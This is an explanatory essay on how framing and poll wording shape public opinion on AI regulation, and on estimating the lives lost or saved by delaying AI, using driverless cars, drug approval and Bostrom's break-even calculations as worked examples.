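Saving 200 of the 600 people means 400 die, so the two certain options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Describing the same facts in different ways is called equivalence framing. The share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points, so at least half of these students would probably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both versions separately.

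A 2014 project repeated the experiment with 36 groups of people and found an effect about half as large as the original. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions don't describe the same outcomes. The effect vanished in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200", but other researchers who made the same change still found it.

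Emphasis framing stresses some facts rather than others. Suppose a woman welcomes AI after reading a leaflet on how it can find tumours early, then fears it after reading another on how it can help terrorists design a virus. She has not contradicted herself, because each leaflet gave her a different reason. If she also learned something new, part of the change is ordinary persuasion rather than a framing effect. Only equivalence framing can show that people are being inconsistent. Emphasis framing can still mislead people if the writer leaves out facts that would have changed their minds.

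### Frames in the AI debate

| Frame | What it stresses | Rival frame | What it stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence is Russian roulette | A deadly bet that nobody needs to make | It is risky surgery | A patient who will die without the operation |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | AI killing everyone at once | "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" | Ageing and disease killing people one by one |
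| Pause | Stopping | Pacing | Continuing more slowly |
| Race | What a rival country gains if one's own slows down | Cooperation | What both countries risk if neither does |

The second row begins with the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom responded with the rival slogan. He also prefers the surgery comparison, and the calculation behind it depends on how fast safety improves. Senator Ted Cruz used the race frame in 2025 when he said that America should beat China by out-innovating it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites his statement as an example of how officials and AI companies use national security to argue against rules.

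All these pairs are emphasis frames. Researchers could turn the last two into equivalence tests by describing one law in full and changing only its label, but nobody appears to have published such a test for "pause" and "pacing".

Whole manifestos can differ in emphasis too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. It finds that MIRI puts survival first, Andreessen growth, and DAIR justice for marginalised communities. Readers could accept most of the facts in all three texts and still not know which policy to support. The paper interprets one text from each camp and does not test how the texts affect readers.

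### Changing the words but keeping the content

Some critics object to writing that AI "thinks" or "decides" because this could make a program sound more capable than it is. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions. In the first half of 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half the versions used human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the others replaced it with neutral wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

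Hou and colleagues had participants answer questions before and after reading about AI's effect on society, the danger of losing control of it, and several other subjects. They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, a kind of likelihood ratio that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, rather than only failing to find one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

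Another 97 people read articles about AI's dangers and rated AI's effect on society much less positively afterward. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, though part of that drop may be due to differences between the questions asked before and after. These readers had no separate control group.

The result suggests that Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" may have frightened his readers less than the attack he was describing did, but the neutral articles in the experiment contained nothing as lurid as that phrase. Participants also took 38 minutes on average to complete the study, and years of reading that AI "thinks" might have an effect that one sitting does not. Hou and her co-authors are university researchers and take no position on whether people should use such language.

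### Changing the facts

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested two accounts of AI's effect on the environment with 2,142 Americans. The positive text explained that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. The negative text warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. A control group read neither. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from −100 to +100.

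| Opinion | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| I will use AI chatbots more in the next six months | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

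Beliefs about the environment shifted about five times as much as support for regulation. The statistically significant effect on support for regulation is fragile, because Brodeur and colleagues tested only for the direction they had predicted. The effect would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. A campaign that changes what people believe about AI may therefore do much less to change which laws they want.

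Both texts could be true, so the people they swayed were not being irrational. Readers of either text also rated themselves as less well informed than the control group did, perhaps because they realised how little they had known. The positive text was about buildings, which probably explains why it raised support for heating subsidies so much. Nobody in the experiment read both texts, whereas many people in a real debate would hear both sides. The three researchers are economists at Canadian universities, not campaigners, and a public research council supported Brodeur's work.

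Campaigners have run their own tests to find out which dangers to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

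This method ranks messages but can't show how many people each would persuade, so even the last-placed message could persuade many. Participants also didn't have to sign a real petition. Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the overall mental health score, and a clumsy message about extinction could have done the same for that theme. Extinction came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the summary describes it as the weakest in every demographic group.

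The result also depends on which themes a test includes. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in the same month how much each of 16 possible problems worried them. Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and jobs. The campaigners' test included none of the top three. People may also worry about one problem but be more willing to sign a petition about another.

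The Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State ran the campaigners' test, and they openly want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, although they write that people in AI safety were "all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They are advising campaigners to use strategic arguments, and they justify this by arguing that rules such as compulsory testing would reduce both everyday and catastrophic harms.

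### Changing a rule's purpose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied whole policies instead of messages. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposed rules for AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each rule was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

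Participants chose safety rules 12 percentage points more often than innovation rules. The gaps between government and company rules and between international and national rules were each about a quarter as large. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both rules had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen the safety rule about 60% of the time.

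The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, so this study gives little reason to think that they have already accepted either a race or a cooperation frame.

The wording of the two purposes favors safety. The safety option mentions people and the harm they would avoid, while the innovation option mentions nobody who would benefit. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing AI's benefits and risks before each set of choices, but "faster cures for disease" might have competed better with safety than "technological innovation" did. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments wanting lasting public support may need to put more weight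 on safety.

Lawmakers can present the same rule, such as compulsory testing, as a way to protect people or as a way to build trust in new products. The study suggests that the first description would serve them better.

### Messengers, counterarguments and time

Brodeur and colleagues also told some readers that the figures came from a scientist and others that they came from a news article. The stated source made almost no difference to readers' beliefs about the environment. The positive text raised the score by 20.4 points when the figures were attributed to a scientist and by 20.7 when attributed to a journalist.

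But neither messenger had an obvious stake in AI. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this had "a sizable persuasive effect".

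It makes sense that an event would persuade people who distrust the executives, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It also gave no sample size and named no sponsor, though calling the optimistic script the "opposition" script suggests that it was working for supporters of regulation. Participants did not believe that script's claims about health and the economy, but a firm working for the other side might have written a more convincing one. A proper test would attribute the same warning to an executive, a campaigner and an independent scientist.

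Making a danger sound closer may do little to increase worry about it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which some participants read that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, and others read that it would by 2030 or 2060. Those given the 2026 date were not significantly more worried than the others.

Counterarguments may matter more than framing. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 people by AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers. Participants estimated the risk from AI before and after reading an argument. When the pollsters listed counterarguments below an argument for AI risk, more people lowered their estimate than raised it.

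A talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite effect, even though the moderator raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched 89 people's survey answers from before and after the talk. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of participants gave the same answer both times and the average rose by only about 6 points. The median rose more because people chose from broad ranges, such as 40–60%, and the middle answer moved up by one range. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

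Soares measured the effect of his own talk on an audience that had chosen to attend, and he had no control group like the one in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines.

None of these AI studies followed people for long enough to show whether the effects last. In a 2011 study that wasn't about AI, Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese could still detect the effects of differently framed news articles after two weeks. That is a long time for one article to matter, but a dispute over a law lasts much longer, and opponents will send out their own messages during it.

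### How polls produce opposite headlines

In the summer of 2024, two polls asked Californians about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In a poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

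AIPI told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave arguments from both sides, including the worry that such laws would hit small developers hardest. The Chamber told people in its poll that "burdensome regulations" like SB 1047 could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California, and then asked for their opinion "given everything you just read". A Democratic strategist quoted by The American Prospect thought AIPI's question was much fairer.

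AIPI then wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters supported the bill. This suggests that AIPI's first result did not depend much on slanted wording, but it doesn't show that most voters had an opinion before the pollsters explained the bill.

The order of questions can also influence answers. In November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, the technology industry group TechNet (2025) asked people how concerned they were that adversaries "like China, could be winning the race on artificial intelligence", and 69% were concerned. The next question was whether they agreed that a single national standard for developing AI was important, and it included a reason for agreeing. After thinking about losing to China, people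 may see a national standard as a way to win.

That same month, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported that 57% opposed and 19% supported efforts to use a military spending law to block states from regulating AI. The institute had publicly warned against overriding state laws. "Block" makes the policy sound like a loss, and "a single national standard" makes it sound tidy. But the phrases aren't fully equivalent, because Congress could block state laws without passing a national one.

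The institute had earlier asked about blocking states from regulating AI "for ten years", without mentioning the military (Toscano and Bailey 2025, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*). The margin was similar, so opposition to the spending law can't explain the whole result.

Some poll questions offer a choice on which almost everyone would pick the same side. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that 86% preferred protecting children online, while 7% preferred generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. The question doesn't measure how much growth people would give up for a particular rule.

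Surveys of experts can contain loaded questions too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection. The survey also asked about good outcomes, but its results on extinction varied with the wording of the question.

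### A drill for readers

Readers can check how much of an argument depends on its frame by restating it in the rival one:

1. Write down the argument's numbers and factual claims without its metaphors.
2. Rewrite it as an opponent would, keeping every number.
3. List what you had to add or leave out.
4. Decide again whether you accept the conclusion.

Suppose someone argues that nobody should build superintelligence because it is like playing Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of killing everyone. Someone else could accept the same risk but compare humanity to a patient who will die without an operation that five patients in six survive.

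The rewritten argument adds a fatal illness, a comparison that suits individuals better than the species, because everyone alive today will die but humanity can continue through its children. It also adds consent, which patients normally give before surgery but most people have not given to the development of superintelligence. It makes waiting more attractive in one respect, because surgeons can learn to operate more safely, whereas the odds in roulette stay the same. Someone who still opposes building superintelligence after considering these points has an argument that doesn't depend on the image of a gun.

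The drill also works on arguments for speed. "If we slow down, China will win the race" becomes "if neither country slows down, both will run the same risk". The remaining claim, that China would keep going if America slowed down, is a factual one about China.

Sometimes the third step yields nothing, as when "a 10% chance of extinction" is reworded as "a 90% chance of survival", which describes the same odds. Anyone who accepts the gamble under one wording and rejects it under the other has to work out how large a risk they would accept, and for what benefit, before relying on either answer.

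## Estimating what is lost when AI is delayed

Anyone deciding how large a risk to accept also has to estimate what they would get for it. People who want AI developed quickly often put this in terms of deaths, arguing that a year's delay kills everyone whom AI would have saved that year. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 165,000 a day, so alarming numbers are easy to produce. But a day's delay would cost 165,000 lives only if AI were going to abolish death on the day it arrived. Leaving those lives out altogether, as people do when they neglect opportunity costs, is the opposite mistake. A fair estimate takes six steps:

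1. Name exactly what someone would delay. A pause in training more powerful models, a city's ban on driverless taxis and a slow drug approval hurt different people.
2. Work out what would happen anyway. If deaths from a disease are already falling, or another treatment is on its way, the delay costs less.
3. Estimate what share of the harm AI would remove, using results from real use if there are any.
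4. Allow for trials, approval and adoption. A car that hardly anyone rides in saves hardly anyone.
5. Ask whether the delay postpones the benefit or ends it. A cure that arrives five years late still helps later patients, but the people who died in those five years have lost it for good.
6. Subtract the harm that the delay prevents.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the easiest case to work through, because they already carry passengers and their crashes are on record. Suppose a law keeps them off American roads for one more year. (A pause in training the largest AI models would be a different delay and might hardly affect them, since the cars already work.)

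The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes up to June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If driverless cars did 5% of the country's driving and cut deaths per mile by the same 82%, they would save about 1,500 lives a year (36,640 × 0.05 × 0.82).

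Driverless cars account for nowhere near 5% of the miles Americans drive. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, so 5% would be 166 billion. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving a little over 4 million miles a week, and the whole industry would have to drive about 800 times as much to reach 5%. At Waymo's pace and the national death rate, a one-year ban on driverless cars would lead to about two more deaths during that year.

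However, the first year is a small part of the loss, because a ban also delays every later stage of adoption. The table shows this with an invented and very fast adoption curve.

| Year | Share of driving, no ban | Lives saved, no ban | Lives saved, one-year ban | Lives lost to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 15% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
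| 4 | 50% | 15,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 70% | 21,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 80% | 24,000 | 21,000 | 3,000 |
| 7 | 80% | 24,000 | 24,000 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 24,000, which is also the number of lives that driverless cars save in a single year once they do 80% of the driving. The two numbers have to match. The ban moves the whole column of lives saved down by one row, so when we subtract one total from the other, everything cancels except the final year. If S(t) is the number of lives saved in year t, the total loss by year T is

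[S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T)] − [S(1) + … + S(T−1)] = S(T).

Slower adoption would spread the loss over more years without changing the total. A supporter of driverless cars can therefore truthfully say that a one-year ban would lead to 24,000 more deaths in total, while an opponent can truthfully say that it would lead to two more next year.

The larger number depends on two assumptions. One is that driverless cars never make up the lost year. If manufacturers used that year to build factories, adoption might be faster afterwards and the loss smaller. The other is that road deaths would otherwise stay at 36,640 a year. They were at 43,230 in 2021 and have fallen year on year for 16 quarters in a row. If automatic braking and better roads halved them by the time driverless cars were common, the loss would also halve, to 12,000.

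Even the starting figure, the number of traffic deaths, varies by source. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put deaths in the first half of 2025 at 18,846, about 10% above NHTSA's figure for the same months. NHTSA leaves out people who die more than 30 days after a crash.

### What the 82% leaves out

Waymo's figure is about injuries, and the company says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three people would have died if human drivers had covered Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. This suggests driverless cars may prevent an even larger share of deaths than of injuries, but these numbers are very small to base a national estimate on.

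The comparison also excludes freeways (motorways), where Waymo has driven relatively little. None of its five areas gets much snow.

Waymo did the analysis itself. It publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can repeat the calculation, and earlier versions of the analysis appeared in peer-reviewed journals. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to account for them. The correction is reasonable, but without it the 82% figure would be about 74%.

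The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provided an outside check. Its researchers excluded duplicate records and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and that the rate of injury crashes was 81% below. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

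Waymo was also the only company to tell the researchers how far its cars had driven. Cars from other manufacturers might be much worse, and a national fleet would include them.

The estimate of 1,500 lives saved in the first year is probably too low in one respect. Waymo counts crashes per vehicle, and the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. When a driverless car avoids a collision with another car, the other driver avoids it too. As long as driverless cars are rare, this could raise the estimate towards 2,700.

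The last step is to subtract the harm that a ban would prevent. Taxi and lorry drivers would keep their jobs for another year, which matters even though lost wages and deaths can't be measured in the same unit. Cheap driverless rides might also lead people to travel more. But if driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, people would have to travel more than five times as far before injuries returned to their old level. Waymo understates its own case by putting the threshold at only 80% more driving.

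### RAND's study of waiting for near-perfect cars

A government could allow driverless cars only once they are almost flawless. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated what would be lost under that policy. They assumed that the cars get safer by driving, so delaying their release also slows their improvement.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of its 500 scenarios. In the first, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of the driving after 40 years. In the second, cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and do 80% of the driving after 30 years. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. The 20-year delay therefore loses 520,000 lives, or 26,000 per year of delay.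 This is close to 24,000 partly by luck, since RAND's scenarios used different assumptions about travel and safety.

Kalra and Groves varied their assumptions and found that releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting for cars 75% or 90% better than human drivers. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, this was true in nearly all the conditions they tried over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

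Experience since then has given less support to the assumption about learning. Waymo reached its 82% with a small fleet, after driving less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Companies apparently don't need to put millions of mediocre cars on the road to make good ones. This weakens the argument for selling a car that is 10% safer than a human driver, but it doesn't support holding back a car that is already 80% safer.

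Kalra herself didn't recommend releasing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought one bad crash could "grind the industry to a halt", which might cause the most deaths of all. Something similar happened to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and the following year General Motors stopped funding the service.

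Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the report. Readers don't have to rely on that assurance, because RAND published the model and let people change its main assumptions.

### The two errors of a drug regulator

The loss from delaying medicines is harder to estimate because nobody knows beforehand which ones will work. A regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people or by holding back one that would have saved lives. Newspapers can photograph people harmed by an approved drug, but most people who die because a drug was held back never learn that it could have helped them. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be slow.

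Caution can still be right. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

An invented example shows the tradeoff between approving a harmful drug and delaying good ones. Ten drugs are waiting for approval. Nine would each save 1,000 people a year, and the tenth would kill 4,000 before doctors noticed. Another year of testing would identify the harmful drug and prevent those 4,000 deaths, but 9,000 people would die waiting for the good drugs. If each good drug saved only 300 people a year, the delay would be worthwhile, because 2,700 people would die waiting and 4,000 would be saved.

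Economists and doctors tried to measure the trade-off in the 1970s. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs had reached British patients first, often by years. He called the gap the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had done little to keep useless ones off the market.

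Critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and was also falling in other countries, so the law couldn't explain the whole drop. A count of new drugs also gives a slightly altered copy of an old medicine the same weight as a cure.

One of Wardell's examples shows how difficult these estimates are. He calculated that practolol, a type of heart drug called a beta blocker, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Other beta blockers did prevent many deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell was right that Americans were dying for lack of such a drug, but American caution had also protected them from practolol.

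The lag has since largely reversed. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency now usually approves new drugs before its European counterpart does. But faster decisions may have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the agency's new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

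### Which steps AI shortens

Rentosertib is a good test of how much time AI can save, because AI helped choose its target in the body and design the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), reports taking an average of 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth developing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. By these figures, AI saves one to three years at this stage.

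Later stages have not sped up in the same way. "You're moving with the speed of traffic", the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters. He has every reason to advertise speed, so the admission is more credible than the boast. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gave the company's timetable for the final trial, which will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first of them had received a dose. If all goes to plan, the remaining four years will look like this:

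| Step | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Produce the first results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

The company identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so approval would come almost 11 years later. Finding patients will take more than half of the remaining time, and waiting for the regulator only an eighth. A faster review would therefore save a few months at most. The regulator could save more time by accepting a smaller or shorter trial, but it would then know less about the drug. AI might help hospitals find suitable patients sooner, but it can't shorten a year of treatment.

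The trial is also necessary. In an earlier one, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and many drugs have looked good at this stage and failed later. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* said of the company's fast early work that "none of these advances matter" if the drugs fail in trials.

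A pause in building more powerful AI in 2026 would not harm rentosertib's future patients, because AI has already designed the drug. The harm would fall on patients who need drugs that nobody has started to design. If better AI would have found such a drug a year sooner, a year's pause could delay its approval, which would probably come in the late 2030s, by up to a year. An estimate of the deaths caused by that delay also has to include the chance that the drug would have failed anyway.

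### Do institutions set the pace?

Rentosertib's timetable fits a more general argument about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that when society benefits will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

They disagree with company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles easily. They are almost as impatient with people who point out that clinical trials take years but don't go on to ask how to make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations. They also complain about resistance to driverless cars that are already safer than human drivers.

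In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI takes decades to spread in fields where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals therefore have reason to wait for better evidence before trusting such a program.

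If this view is right, a one-year pause in improving AI's abilities means losing less than a year of AI's benefits. For example, if hospitals need ten years to make good use of today's AI, their patients may lose little when the next model comes a year late.

The comparison with the bus fails when better AI improves the drugs waiting to be tested. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. An AI that could pick drugs with a two-in-ten chance of success would double the number of new medicines without shortening any trials, so delaying it would mean a large loss even if no institution changed. Whether such an AI is close depends on biology and data, as Emma Pierson argued when she explained why she would rather wait for a cancer cure.

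Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their essay to announce a new research organisation that will study these bottlenecks, so they too have a professional interest in the answer. But the evidence here is Insilico's own timetable, which supports their argument even though Insilico would gain from showing that AI makes medicine fast.

They also separate two policies that people often treat as one. A government could slow the development of the most powerful models and also pay for more trial sites, so that patients get new drugs sooner than they would with neither policy. People who say that a pause would kill patients should therefore be asked what they have done about trials, and so should people who say that trials are the real obstacle and a pause would be harmless.

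### Postponed or lost for good

All these estimates assume that the delay ends. Some people who oppose a pause think it might not. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite delay at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. Such restrictions could eventually end, so his figure is not the chance of losing AI's benefits permanently. He pointed out that some prominent people want a very long delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, has called for an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Nick Bostrom also worries about a pause "ossifying into permanent relinquishment".

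A pause on AI could plausibly outlast the reasons for it, because whoever ends it will be blamed if a disaster follows, just as a drug regulator is blamed for approving a bad drug. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Aircraft improved greatly afterwards, but no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025.

An earlier pause in genetics research also gives some support to Katja Grace's reply that people won't forget about a technology as useful as AI's supporters expect. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met the following February, agreed on safety rules and recommended that most of the work resume. But they had paused only particular experiments and had arranged a meeting to decide what to do next. A general halt to AI would be broader and might not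 include a plan for such a meeting. It would also get harder to enforce as computing became cheaper, and one large country could end it by leaving.

Even a small chance of a very long delay can greatly increase the expected loss from a pause. If a pause is meant to last one year but has a 2% chance of lasting 50, its expected length is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or almost two years, which nearly doubles the expected loss. With a 10% chance, the expected length is nearly six years. An estimate that includes this risk should also include the chance that fast development leads to an accident and then to a ban, as Kalra feared for driverless cars. Nobody has a good estimate of either chance.

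Legislators can influence the first one. If they write a law that expires after two years unless they renew it, people who want the pause to continue have to make the case for it. But the law might expire before researchers have learned what they needed the time to learn.

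## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

If AI is delayed, people will die who would have been saved by it, but researchers may also gain time to make a catastrophe less likely. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and the answer depends heavily on which unit a person picks. Lives are the simplest, years of life are more precise, and someone who cares about humanity's whole future needs a unit that includes people who haven't been born.

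### A break-even calculation

Nick Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 62 million more of them. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.24%.

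AI will probably not prevent every death. If it prevented a tenth of them, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths, and the delay would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.076 percentage points.

Whether a year of safety work can achieve such a cut depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. The table shows the calculation for three estimates mentioned earlier. The estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so the rows are only illustrations.

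| Chance of extinction before the delay | Share of it that a year must remove if AI would prevent all deaths | Share if AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Evan Hubinger's estimate was higher) | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| 5% (median AI researcher in 2023) | 15% | 1.5% |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | More than all of it | 20% |

Someone who shares the superforecasters' opinion and expects AI to end death should oppose even a delay that made AI perfectly safe, but someone who agrees with Hubinger should accept a year's delay if it reduces the danger by about a thirteenth.

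Counting lives gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 5. If AI only cured whatever was killing people, those it saved might live another ten years on average, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the break-even point would then fall from 0.76 points to a quarter of that, 0.19. But if AI could make old people young again, anyone who died just before it arrived would miss centuries of life.

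### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from that second possibility and asks what would give people alive today the longest lives. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

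Now suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for a better quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the value of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If AI extended life by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit would fall to 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

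The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, which few people favour. To Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a ban of unlimited length, seem to favour building it eventually.

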